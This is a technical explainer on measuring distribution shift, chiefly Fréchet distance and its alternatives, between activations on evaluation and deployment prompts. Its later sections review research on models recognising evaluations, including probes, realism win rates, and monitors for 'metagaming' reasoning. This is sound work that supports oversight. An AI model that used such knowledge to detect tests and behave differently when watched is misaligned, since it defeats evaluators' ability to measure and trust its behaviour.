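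Moving whole groups matters because messages from one user resemble each other. Suppose each user sends 20 messages, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.5 in every coordinate. The bias is then 10.5 times as large in the mean term, and 5.75 times as large in the covariance term, as for independent messages. Reshuffling single messages would break up these groups and produce distances that are too small, so the test would report a difference even between two sets of users from the same population.

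Groups of very different sizes cause another problem. If each test prompt is independent but some users send hundreds of messages, the groups are not interchangeable even if their content is. Keeping one randomly chosen conversation per user solves this but discards data.

An analyst who wants to test only the covariance term should subtract each data set's mean before pooling. Otherwise, a difference between the means inflates the spread of the reshuffled data and makes a change in covariance harder to detect. Subtracting the means makes the test approximate, because they are estimated with error.

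A large p-value is weak evidence of similarity when samples are small. Ponde and colleagues reshuffled labels to compare the covariance matrices of 100 hateful and 100 other tweets in 50 dimensions. If the 50 directions had equal variance and the total variance were 50, chance alone would produce a Fréchet covariance term of about 12.75, so only a large change would stand out. With enough data, the test will give a small p-value even when the difference is too small to matter.

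### A baseline from the deployment data

An analyst can judge the size of a distance by comparing it with the distance between two parts of the deployment data, computed in the same way. The simplest way to get these parts is to split the users at random into two halves. Since both halves come from the same source, the distance between them is entirely sampling error.

The sizes of the parts must match those in the real comparison. With 520 evaluation prompts and 10,000 deployment prompts, comparing two halves of 5,000 would give only about a fifth of the real comparison's bias, most of which comes from the small evaluation set. A better baseline compares 520 randomly drawn deployment prompts with the other 9,480. Repeating the draw many times gives the range of distances to expect if the evaluation prompts are effectively a random sample of deployment prompts.

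If the evaluation data are at a distance of 9 from deployment and the baseline averages 5, the true distance is roughly 4. This is approximate because the baseline reproduces the sampling error of deployment data, and the bias is smaller for evaluation data that vary less than deployment data. Subtracting the baseline then makes the evaluation data look closer to deployment than they are. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.95, the baseline would be about 14.1 and the estimate for the narrower set 13.7, so subtracting would give a negative distance.

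Unlike a random split, a comparison of the first half of a month's deployment data with the second reflects any change in what users ask, as well as sampling error. If evaluation data are no farther from deployment data than one two-week period is from the next, replacing the test prompts with a new sample of user prompts may not bring the test much closer to future use.

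## Distributions that agree in mean and covariance and still differ

More data reduces the sampling error in a Fréchet distance, but the distance still can't detect a difference that leaves the means and covariances unchanged. For example, a single coordinate might follow a standard normal distribution in the evaluation data and be +1 or −1 with equal probability in the deployment data. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0.

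The points still have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The cheapest pairing sends every positive value to +1 and every negative value to −1, so the true squared 2-Wasserstein distance is

E(|X| − 1)² = 1 + 1 − 2E|X| = 2 − 2√(2/π) ≈ 0.40

*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) extends the example to any number of dimensions by placing an independent ±1 variable along each eigenvector of a Gaussian's covariance matrix, scaled to match the Gaussian's variance in that direction. The Fréchet distance between the resulting distribution and the Gaussian is still 0, but the true squared distance is 40% of the total variance. A non-Gaussian distribution is also at Fréchet distance 0 from the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, so for every distribution that varies at all, there is a different distribution at Fréchet distance 0 from it.

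Distributions with the same mean and variance can carry different risks. Suppose harm occurs when a score exceeds 3. A standard normal score then causes harm on 0.135% of inputs, while a score equally likely to be 1 or −1 never does. A score that follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, causes harm on 0.69% of inputs even after rescaling to variance 1. Cantelli's inequality limits the harm rate to at most 10% for any score with mean 0 and variance 1, and any rate from 0 to just under 10% is possible.

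### A lower bound for every pair of distributions

Gelbrich proved in 1990 that the Gaussian formula never exceeds the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two distributions with the given means and covariances. This follows from the earlier derivation, which found the largest average product E(X·Y) that a valid joint covariance matrix allows. Every pairing of two distributions has a valid joint covariance matrix, so no pairing can exceed that maximum, but some distributions have no pairing that reaches it.

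Gelbrich also showed that the formula is exact when both distributions are elliptical with the same profile. Ansari and Rüschendorf (2026), in *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions*, write an elliptical variable as

X = μ + R A U

where μ is the mean, U is a random direction, R is a random distance independent of U, and A is a matrix that stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. The covariance matrix fixes the ellipsoid. The distribution of R, the radial law, determines how quickly the points thin out away from the centre. Gaussian and Student-t distributions are both elliptical, but their radial laws differ.

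Ansari and Rüschendorf show that the squared distance between two elliptical distributions with different radial laws has a third term in addition to the mean and covariance terms. This term usually has no closed formula, so they compute upper and lower bounds. Their figures for a Gaussian and a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom imply that, when the covariances agree, the third term is about 20% of the total variance in 2 dimensions, 24% in 10, 33% in 100 and 40% in a million. It grows because a Gaussian's points in many dimensions all lie at nearly the same distance from the centre, while the distances of the Student-t points still vary. Activations could differ in this way if some deployment prompts produced much longer vectors than others, while test prompts all produced vectors of similar length.

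By Gelbrich's bound, the evaluation and deployment data differ by at least the Fréchet distance between them, after allowing for sampling error. They may differ by more, so a small distance does not prove that they are similar.

### A rare cluster in the deployment data

Deployment data may also contain a few inputs of a kind no tester thought of. Suppose the evaluation data are standard normal along one direction. In deployment, 99.9% of inputs follow the same distribution, and the other 0.1% form a cluster of the same width, shifted by a distance D. With p = 0.001, the deployment mean is pD and the variance is 1 + p(1 − p)D².

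At D = 30, the mean moves by only 0.03, so the mean term is 0.0009. The standard deviation rises to 1.38, so the covariance term is (1.38 − 1)², or about 0.14. The true squared distance is about 0.71. At D = 5, the mean term is 0.000025 and the covariance term is 0.00015, while the true squared distance is about 0.0035.

With 10,000 inputs in each data set, chance adds about 0.0003 to the Fréchet distance along this single direction, which is more than the cluster at distance 5 adds. Along 100 such directions, chance adds about 0.5. A smaller sample of 1,000 deployment inputs has a 37% probability of missing the cluster entirely.

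Even when the covariance term is large enough to notice, an evaluator cannot infer its cause from its size. If every deployment input came from a single normal distribution with standard deviation 1.38, the covariance term would be 0.14, the same as in the cluster example. But 1.5% of inputs would exceed a threshold of 3, compared with 0.23% in the cluster example. The two cases also call for different responses, because an evaluator can write tests for a cluster once someone has found it.

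Gelbrich's guarantee does not hold for KL divergence. For the cluster at distance 30, the true KL divergence of deployment from evaluation is about 0.44, but Gaussian fits give 0.13. If the evaluation data contained the cluster and the deployment data did not, the true value would be at most 0.001 and the Gaussian value 0.08. Fitting Gaussians can therefore underestimate or overestimate the divergence, so the fitted value cannot safely replace the true one in the earlier bound on the harm rate.

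### Tests of the Gaussian assumption on real features

Researchers have checked the assumption of normality mostly on image features. Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, tested each of Inception's 2,048 features for normality on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and all of them failed. Inception replaces negative values with 0 before averaging, so its features cannot be negative and many pile up near 0. *TREND* (2021) left out that step and measured kurtosis, which reflects how heavy the tails are. The kurtosis averaged 28.6, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

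*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) argues that Inception features also depart from normality because they form clusters, which the network's last layer needs in order to sort images well into 1,000 classes. Three tests rejected normality for both the Inception and CLIP features of 30,000 COCO photographs. In *Beyond FVD* (2024), the same tests rejected normality for features of all eleven video collections but not for simulated Gaussian data.

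These rejections don't necessarily make the Fréchet distance inaccurate. With tens of thousands of images, a test can detect deviations too small to matter. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) warns that Mardia's test, which several of these studies used, may reject normality in high dimensions when the deviation is mild and harmless. The Fréchet distance can also be accurate for data that aren't Gaussian. If the deployment data are a copy of the evaluation data, shifted and stretched along perpendicular axes, the formula is exact for any shape of distribution, because that transformation is the optimal transport map. The error depends on how much the shapes of the two distributions differ, which a normality test on either data set does not measure.

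### Experiments in which the distance misled

The *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024) compared a round two-dimensional Gaussian with a mixture of four Gaussian clusters centred at (λ, 0), (0, λ), (−λ, 0) and (0, −λ). As λ grew, each cluster had to shrink to keep the overall covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance was 0 at every separation, and extrapolating to an infinite sample did not reveal the difference. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares pairwise similarities, rose steadily with λ. If the clusters shrank to points, they would form the two-coordinate version of the ±1 example, turned by 45°.

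Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of 512 photographs. The adjusted images still looked like noise, but their Fréchet distance to the photographs was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 other photographs.

This comparison exaggerates the failure. With 512 images and 2,048 features, the 58.6 is sampling error. Much of that error is absent for the noise images because Chen fitted them to that particular sample of photographs. In a fairer experiment, Chen drew features from a fixed two-cluster distribution with the mean and covariance of real CIFAR-10 features. At 2,000 points per set, the Fréchet distance to real features was 24.5 for these draws and 24.3 for other real features. At 25,000, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. The artificial features no longer scored better than real ones,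 but the distance could not distinguish the two at either sample size. Chen's own score, ZID, combines nearest-neighbour comparisons with kernel comparisons at two scales. A permutation test with ZID distinguished the artificial features from real ones in all 20 repetitions at 2,000 points.

Jayasumana and colleagues also generated images for 1,633 prompts with the full version of an image generator called Muse and with a version that they stopped early to make its images worse. Human raters preferred the full version's image 92.5% of the time and the other version's 6.9% of the time. The early-stopped version nevertheless had the better Fréchet Inception Distance, 18.42 against 21.40, where lower is better. CMMD, their proposed replacement for that distance, ranked the full version higher, as the raters did.

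However, this is weak evidence against the Gaussian assumption. As *TRIG* (2026) notes, CMMD changes both the features, from Inception to CLIP, and the distance, from Fréchet to MMD. The Kernel Inception Distance, an MMD on the original Inception features, also gave the worse model the better score. The features are therefore a likely cause of the disagreement, as they were in the face-generation experiments by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues.

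### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

MMD starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two points are. Its square is

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

where X and X′ are independent evaluation points, and Y and Y′ are independent deployment points. If the data sets have the same distribution, points are as similar across them as within them, and the result is 0. With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), MMD is 0 only in that case. It also has an unbiased estimator, unlike the Fréchet distance.

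The difficulty is choosing the bandwidth σ, the distance over which the kernel treats points as similar. For the ±1 example, MMD² is 0.044 at σ = 1 but less than 0.00000001 at σ = 10. A very wide kernel responds mainly to differences in the mean and variance, so it has the same weakness as the Fréchet distance. Similarly, Chen points out that the Kernel Inception Distance, which uses a polynomial kernel, is 0 whenever all moments up to the third agree, as they do in the ±1 example.

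MMD with a Gaussian kernel is also poor at detecting rare clusters. If a share p of deployment inputs moves away, MMD² is proportional to p², so the 0.1% cluster changes it by about one part in a million. Once the cluster is several bandwidths away, moving it farther hardly changes MMD², because its similarity to the other points is already close to 0. With 100,000 points per data set and σ = 1, sampling noise would still be larger than the change caused by the cluster. The Fréchet distance would detect the cluster at distance 30 with far fewer points.

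Energy distance needs no bandwidth. It replaces similarities with ordinary distances:

2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

The energy distance is a form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with −|x − y| as the kernel, and it is 0 only for identical distributions. It is 0.20 between a standard normal and a variable that is ±1 with equal probability, although the two have the same mean and variance. If two datasets differ only because one has a fraction p of its data in a separate cluster, the distance keeps growing as the cluster moves away, but it is proportional to p².

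Computing either measure in full requires comparing every pair of points, so doubling the data quadruples the work. Neither measure splits into a mean term and a covariance term. *CADMA* (2026), a paper on evaluating generators, objects that CMMD, like the Fréchet Inception Distance, gives a single number that does not separate poor quality from poor variety.

### Sliced Wasserstein distance

Estimating the true 2-Wasserstein distance from samples takes a very large amount of data in high dimensions. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIND* that the estimate's error shrinks only as n^(−1/d) for n points in d dimensions. Halving the error in 100 dimensions would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many points. An exact algorithm also takes time proportional to n³.

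The sliced distance avoids this by using one dimension at a time. It projects both samples onto a random direction, sorts the projected values, matches them by rank and averages the squared differences. It then averages the results over many directions. Averaged over all possible directions, the distance is 0 only if the distributions are identical. Berthet and colleagues call their version for image features MIND, and multiply it by 3d to bring it close to the usual scale of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They recommend using 5,000 images and 100 to 1,000 directions. They found that MIND ranked a generator's training stages about as well with 5,000 images as FID did with 50,000, and took less than a hundredth of the time to compute.

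Another test used sets of ImageNet pictures in which 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% had been replaced with photographs of faces, and checked whether each measure ordered the mixtures correctly. With 5,000 or more images, MIND and MMD did equally well and the Fréchet distance did worse. Even the smallest share of faces, 1%, is ten times the share of the cluster in the example above.

They also tried to reduce the measured distances without visibly improving the images. They took 4,096 copies of one image and made changes too small to see, moving the copies' features towards a set of points with the same mean and covariance as real data. This reduced the Fréchet distance to 11% of its original value, MMD to 12% and MIND to 31%, so MIND fell least. MMD's fall may be partly due to its bandwidth, since MMD with a wide kernel depends mainly on the mean and covariance.

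Projecting onto random directions can hide large differences in high dimensions. In the ±1 example with 2,048 independent coordinates, the true squared distance is 828, but MIND would be less than 0.001. This is because a random direction mixes all the coordinates, and a weighted sum of so many independent ±1 values is almost exactly normal. Similarly, a cluster 30 units away along one coordinate would typically appear only about 0.7 units away along a random direction. An analyst who suspects a difference along a particular direction should therefore test that direction separately.

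### Mixtures of Gaussians

If the data form clusters, one can fit a separate Gaussian to each. Luzi and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture to each set of image features and compute the Fréchet distance between every component of one mixture and every component of the other. They then match the components to minimize the total distance, weighting each component by its share of the data.

The resulting distance is never smaller than the true 2-Wasserstein distance between the fitted mixtures, because it is the minimum over only some of the possible pairings. The overestimate can be large. In the ±1 example, the evaluation data are one Gaussian and the deployment data are two components of zero width, at +1 and −1. Each component has a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 from the evaluation Gaussian, so the squared mixture distance is 2, about five times the true squared distance. If both fits are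 good, the true distance lies between the Fréchet distance and the mixture distance.

The method keeps some of the Fréchet distance's clarity because each pair of matched components has its own mean and covariance terms. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. Luzi and colleagues chose 15 components for Inception features, which requires estimating 15 covariance matrices, each with about 2.1 million distinct entries. A sample of 50,000 provides only about 3,300 points per component on average, and a cluster with 0.1% of the data would contain 50 points. The computation took about two minutes longer than the ordinary Fréchet distance.

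### A trained classifier

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell evaluation inputs from deployment inputs, then measure its accuracy on inputs it has not seen. Accuracy reliably above 50% on balanced data shows that the distributions differ. A classifier could label the ±1 example almost perfectly by checking for values of exactly +1 or −1. A linear classifier, which can only apply a single cut-off here, would reach at most about 67% accuracy. The classifier can also work directly on text, and its scores show which deployment inputs look least like evaluation inputs.

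Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the classifier may have had too little data or been unsuited to the difference. In one of Chen's experiments, each set contained 200 images with 128 features each, and half of the images were for training. When Chen removed two of CIFAR-10's ten classes from one set, the classifier test detected the change in only 15% of trials. High accuracy can come from a difference that is irrelevant to harm. For example, if every test prompt ends with the same formatting instruction, that instruction alone is enough to identify the data set.

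A rare cluster barely affects a classifier's overall accuracy. For the 0.1% cluster at either distance, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.05% of the time.

| Measure | Normal and ±1 | 0.1% cluster at distance 5 | 0.1% cluster at distance 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.14 |
| True squared 2-Wasserstein distance | 0.40 | 0.0035 | 0.71 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 | 0.044 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
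| Energy distance | 0.20 | 0.000008 | 0.00006 |
| Gaussian-mixture distance | 2 | 0.025 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 100% | 50.05% | 50.05% |

The rows have different scales, so a larger number does not mean a measure is more sensitive. But none of these measures is a dependable way to find the cluster at distance 5. An analyst worried about rare inputs should look for them directly, for instance by reading the deployment inputs farthest from any test input.

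### The Gaussian distance as a first check

The Fréchet distance requires no bandwidth, number of components or training run, and it separates a change in the mean from a change in covariance. It also limits how much linear scores can differ. If the distance is 0.01, the mean and standard deviation of any weighted sum of the coordinates whose squared weights sum to 1 each differ by at most 0.1 between the data sets. This guarantee holds for non-Gaussian data, but it does not cover the tails.

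It also detects some important changes well. Chen compared many measures on real image features, with 200 images per set, and used permutation tests for most of them, including those in the next table. The table shows how often each measure detected missing classes, a change similar to a test set that lacks whole kinds of request.

| Measure | 2 of 10 CIFAR-10 classes missing | 100 of 200 Tiny-ImageNet classes missing |
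|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 93% | 94% |
| Kernel Inception Distance | 88% | 82% |
| ZID | 85% | 80% |
| MIND | 83% | 65% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 30% |

Of the established measures, the Fréchet distance was also the most sensitive to changes in linear dependence between features, which it detected in 87% of trials. This fits its use of the full covariance matrix. It did poorly when Chen changed skewness, kurtosis or nonlinear dependence and then restored the original mean and covariance.

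The Fréchet distance also usually missed a small loss of spread, which was less expected. When Chen moved every CIFAR-10 feature 5% closer to its mean, the Fréchet distance detected the change in 8% of trials and ZID detected it in 97%. The likely cause is finite-sample bias, which also made the narrower test set in an earlier example look closer to deployment. The Gaussian assumption doesn't explain the failure, because the covariance does change here.

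Total variance, a simpler statistic computed from the same covariance matrices, can avoid this problem. With 100 independent Gaussian coordinates and 100 points per set, shrinking one set by 5% changes its total variance by about five standard errors. Unlike the Fréchet distance, a comparison of total variances also shows which data set is more spread out.

It therefore makes sense to compute the Fréchet distance and the ratio of total variances first, with a permutation test for each. If either shows a clear difference, the mean and covariance terms help to locate it. If neither does, MMD at a narrow and a medium bandwidth may detect differences that don't appear in the mean or covariance. In Chen's experiments, a kernel test with a bandwidth of about a sixth of the median distance between points detected nonlinear dependence in 94% of trials but was weak at detecting shifts in the mean.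 A test with the bandwidth set to the median distance detected those shifts in 85% of trials.

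## Evaluation and deployment prompts inside language models

No published study appears to have computed a full-covariance distance between a language model's activations on evaluation prompts and on deployment prompts. The closest measurements compare text. Kaur compared attack prompts with ordinary chatbot queries, and Seegmiller and Preum compared samples of 1,000 user prompts from different periods, user groups and places. Researchers who study activations have mostly used linear probes, which respond mainly to differences in the mean. Other researchers have a model classify transcripts as evaluation or deployment.

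### Directions that separate tests from chats

A linear probe scores an activation by its projection on one direction. The AUROC is the usual measure of how well these scores separate two data sets. Here it is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen evaluation prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. It is 0.5 for a probe that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

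Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from six sets of contrasting prompts. At each of the model's 80 layers, they used the difference between the average activations of a set's two sides as the probe direction. To score a new prompt, they projected every token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results. The best layer for each set had an AUROC between 0.642 and 0.829 on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models can tell about their own circumstances. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layers on those same questions, which favours the probes. Still, the probe they went on to use reached 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters.

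In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) applied the same idea to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They derived the direction from only 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They calibrated the probe on 200 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 200 from benchmarks of mathematics and truthfulness. They then tested it on 100 other WildChat prompts and 100 from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 for every model.

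The result depended heavily on where in the model the activations came from. In the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, which means the probe tended to rank chats as more test-like than tests. In Nemotron, the largest model, activations from the last token gave an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers, but this fell to chance in later layers. Averaging activations over tokens also separated the prompts in the middle layers.

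If a probe's scores are Gaussian with the same variance in both data sets, an AUROC of 0.7 means that their averages are 0.74 standard deviations apart. This shift adds 0.74² = 0.55 times the variance along the probe's direction to the mean term of the Fréchet distance. If that direction has a thousandth of the total variance, the addition is only 0.055% of the total variance, which sampling error could easily hide. A probe aimed at one direction can therefore detect a difference that a distance over all directions could miss.

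### Format, topic and system prompt

In these studies, the evaluation prompts come largely from benchmarks and the deployment prompts from chats, so a probe that appears to detect testing might only detect multiple-choice questions.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated prompt format from purpose using four groups of prompts: standard benchmark questions, conversational test items, ordinary chats, and chats that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. She trained one probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only the benchmark questions and ordinary chats, as in earlier work, and another on all four groups. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluation.

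| Probe | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Ordinary chats | Chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two groups | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned the format, since rewriting chats in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect on it. The second probe's success is weaker evidence that the model represents testing itself, because the probe may have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts. Its conversational test items all came from one dialogue collection, MuTual, and the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as evaluation, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' probe flagged 37% to 100% of the prompts in four tests of deception.

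The confound also affects models' explicit judgements. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models whether transcripts came from an evaluation. The best AUROC was 0.714 on an ordinary collection of transcripts and 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts. The AUROC of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

An analyst could compute distances between the same four groups. The distance between benchmark questions and ordinary chats reflects differences in both format and purpose. Using chats rewritten in the benchmark format holds format roughly fixed. If the distance is large for ordinary chats but small for rewritten ones, format explains most of the difference. The same model should rewrite both the benchmark questions and the chats, because rewriting leaves traces of the model that did it.

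Topic is another confound, and it can affect both terms of the distance. Suppose that coding prompts centre on +2 along some direction and all other prompts on −2, each with variance 1, in both evaluation and deployment. Coding makes up 90% of the evaluation data and 50% of the deployment data. The evaluation data then has mean 1.6 and variance 2.44, and the deployment data has mean 0 and variance 5. This gives a mean term of 2.56 and a covariance term of 0.45, although neither kind of prompt differs between the datasets. Both terms become zero if the analyst weights the two topics equally in each dataset.

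The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation, can also shift every activation in a data set. If all tests share one system prompt and production uses another, the difference appears mostly in the mean term. If each company that deploys the model writes its own system prompt, the variety adds to the covariance of the deployment data. Nayan and colleagues found that even explicitly telling models in the system prompt that they were being tested had no consistent effect on how well they distinguished tests from real use. The AUROC fell in 21 of 35 models and rose in the other 14.

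### Asking which transcript is real

Behavioural methods use the model itself as the classifier. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute showed models two coding transcripts in random order and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. When the tasks came from real sessions and only the environment was simulated, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. When the tasks offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could tell the simulated transcripts from real ones. The simulated environment was therefore fairly convincing, and the remaining difference came largely from the task.

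*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a similar comparison to calculate a realism win rate. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared each test transcript with many real ones, one pair at a time, and picked the more realistic of each pair. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the test, so 50% means that it cannot distinguish test transcripts from real ones. The tests came from Petri, a tool in which one model simulates the users and tools that another model interacts with. In 50 tests of whether a coding model would cheat on an impossible task, the average win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when Petri had access to real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

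These win rates can be converted to AUROC, the scale used for the probe results. If a judge gives each transcript a fixed realism score and picks the transcript with the higher score, the win rate is 1 minus the AUROC. A win rate of 4.6% then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.954, and 32.8% to 0.672.

The win rate also depends on which real transcripts are used for comparison. When Kissane and colleagues had the judge compare real transcripts with one another, it rated harmful WildChat conversations the least realistic. A test about a harmful request could therefore have a low win rate even if it exactly copied something a user had sent. In a high-stakes scenario about the model's own shutdown, using real system prompts and code left the win rate near 0%, while rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%.

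Judges also have a position bias. Sonnet 4.5 is more likely to call a transcript real when it comes second, and Opus 4.5 has a weaker version of this bias. Showing each pair in both orders only partly solves the problem, because a judge that ignored the content and always chose the second transcript would still produce a win rate of exactly 50%, the same as for perfectly realistic tests. A stronger bias pulls a low win rate closer to 50%, so evaluators should also have the judge rate each transcript separately.

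*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) repeated the measurement on newer models. At each step of a test, the method generated and revised several possible actions for the simulated environment, and the model under test chose the one that looked most like real use. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The model under test also judged the finished transcript, so part of the gain may reflect its own idea of realism. That is relevant if the concern is that this model will recognise the test, but a different model might still easily tell test transcripts from deployment transcripts.

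The wording of the question also affects the result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, reports that prompts which bring it out in one model family may not do so in another. A fixed set of prompts underestimated the AUROC by up to 0.08.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared traditional tests with production traffic and with simulated deployment, in which a model writes the next response to a real conversation. GPT-5.2 generated the responses in all three settings. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then classified the transcripts. Monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how its overseers work.

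| Measure | Traditional tests | Production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rate in simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. The classifier's written reasoning mostly cited format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in production were often conversations in which users informally tested the model or asked for help with school assignments. These results are strong evidence that replaying real conversations removes most of the obvious signs of a test, but they do not show which features of the prompts or activations differ, or by how much.

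### What a linear probe misses

The earlier pair of data sets, with correlations +0.9 and −0.9, have equal means, so a direction computed from the difference between their sample means is entirely sampling noise. Every linear probe, whatever its direction, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because any weighted sum of the coordinates is symmetric around 0 in both data sets and a deployment score is therefore as likely to be above an evaluation score as below it.

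The scores can still have different distributions. Along (1, −1), their standard deviation is 0.32 in the evaluation data and 1.38 in the deployment data. With a single cut-off at 0.56, 96% of evaluation scores fall below it and 34% of deployment scores fall above it, so 65% are classified correctly overall. Applying the cut-off to the absolute value of the score raises this to 80%.

The best classifier, as described earlier, checks whether the two coordinates have the same sign. This works because the log ratio of the densities depends only on their product:

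ln(deployment density / evaluation density) = −9.47 × x₁x₂

The sign of the product is correct with probability

½ + arcsin(0.9)/π = 0.856

The product has an AUROC of 0.95 when used as a score. For any pair with correlations +ρ and −ρ, its AUROC is (1 + ρ)/2, so it falls to 0.6 at ρ = 0.2. Over deployment data, the log ratio averages 9.47 × 0.9 = 8.53, which is the KL divergence computed earlier.

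A quadratic probe has a weight for every coordinate, every square and every product of two coordinates. The squares alone would not help it separate the two datasets here, because flipping the sign of one coordinate turns the evaluation data into the deployment data and leaves every square unchanged.

Quadratic probes take a lot of compute to train because they have a parameter for every product of two coordinates. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes training linear and quadratic probes to tell singular from plural words. With 512 coordinates, a full quadratic probe has 131,841 parameters and took 44 minutes to train, compared with 38 seconds for a linear probe. With 768 or more coordinates, training the full quadratic probe exceeded the computing budget. With 4,096, it would have about 8.4 million parameters. The linear probe was accurate enough for this task, so the result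 doesn't show how often quadratic probes are worth the extra compute. The paper also describes reducing the activations to 16, 32 or 64 directions first, which makes quadratic probes feasible to train but can discard the products that matter.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses a covariance probe that measures how coordinates vary together across the tokens of a single input. The covariance in the Fréchet distance instead describes how the vectors of different inputs vary around their mean. Two data sets can match in either kind of covariance and differ in the other.

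Devbunova cautions that her results do not rule out non-linear representations of evaluation awareness. A linear probe could therefore score near chance even if the covariance term is large. Testing for such a term would require the same controls for format and topic, because both can change correlations as easily as means.

### Longer transcripts look less spread out

When activations are averaged over tokens, a difference in prompt length can create a large covariance term. Suppose that token activations are independent and follow the same distribution in both data sets, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. If evaluation prompts have 100 tokens and deployment transcripts have 400, each coordinate of the average has variance 0.01 in the evaluation data and 0.0025 in the deployment data, a fourfold difference.

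The standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.05, so each coordinate adds (0.1 − 0.05)² = 0.0025 to the Fréchet distance. The total is 10.24, a quarter of the evaluation data's total variance. The KL divergence of deployment from evaluation is about 1,300. Both values come entirely from the covariances, because the means are equal. With enough data, a permutation test would give a very small p-value, because the averaged vectors do differ in spread. An analyst might then wrongly report that users' requests are less varied than test prompts, when the spread differs only because users' transcripts are longer.

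Dependence between neighbouring tokens does not remove the effect. If tokens k places apart have correlation 0.9ᵏ, the variances rise to about 0.17 and 0.046, and the first is still 3.7 times the second. Differences that affect a whole prompt, such as its topic, weaken the effect. If each prompt's centre varies around the common mean with variance 0.01, the variances become 0.02 and 0.0125, a ratio of 1.6.

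In Devbunova's raw data, the evaluation prompts were longer, with a median of 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for chat prompts. If each prompt were represented by an average over independent tokens, the chats would have about 2.2 times the variance of the benchmark questions. She avoided this by using only the last token. She also matched the lengths by dividing the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drawing equal numbers of questions and chats from each range, which left 1,076 prompts in each group.

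An analyst who needs averages can take the same number of tokens from every transcript, which removes the artefact caused by differences in length. The tokens must come from comparable positions, since the first tokens of a conversation may differ from later ones. Matching transcripts by length also works, but it discards deployment transcripts that are longer than every test transcript. If the model behaves badly in those transcripts, the matched comparison leaves out the most important part of the difference. It is better to report the distance both with and without matching.

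### How to compute the distance

The following procedure combines these controls with the sampling precautions described earlier.

1. State which product, users and period the deployment data cover. Draw the same number of inputs from each data set, with at most one per user or prompt template.
2. Prepare two comparisons, one with the inputs as they are and one with inputs matched on length, topic and format.
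3. Run both data sets through the same model, with the same numerical precision. Keep each data set's own system prompt to measure the whole difference, or give both the same one to compare the inputs alone.
4. Record activations at a few layers and token positions fixed in advance.
5. Use separate deployment data to find about 50 directions with the most variance. Add any direction of special interest, such as that of a probe, and make all the directions perpendicular.
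6. Compute both means and both covariance matrices, A and B, along these directions, and put them into the formula for the Fréchet distance. If rounding gives √A B √A any tiny negative eigenvalues, set them to 0 before taking square roots.
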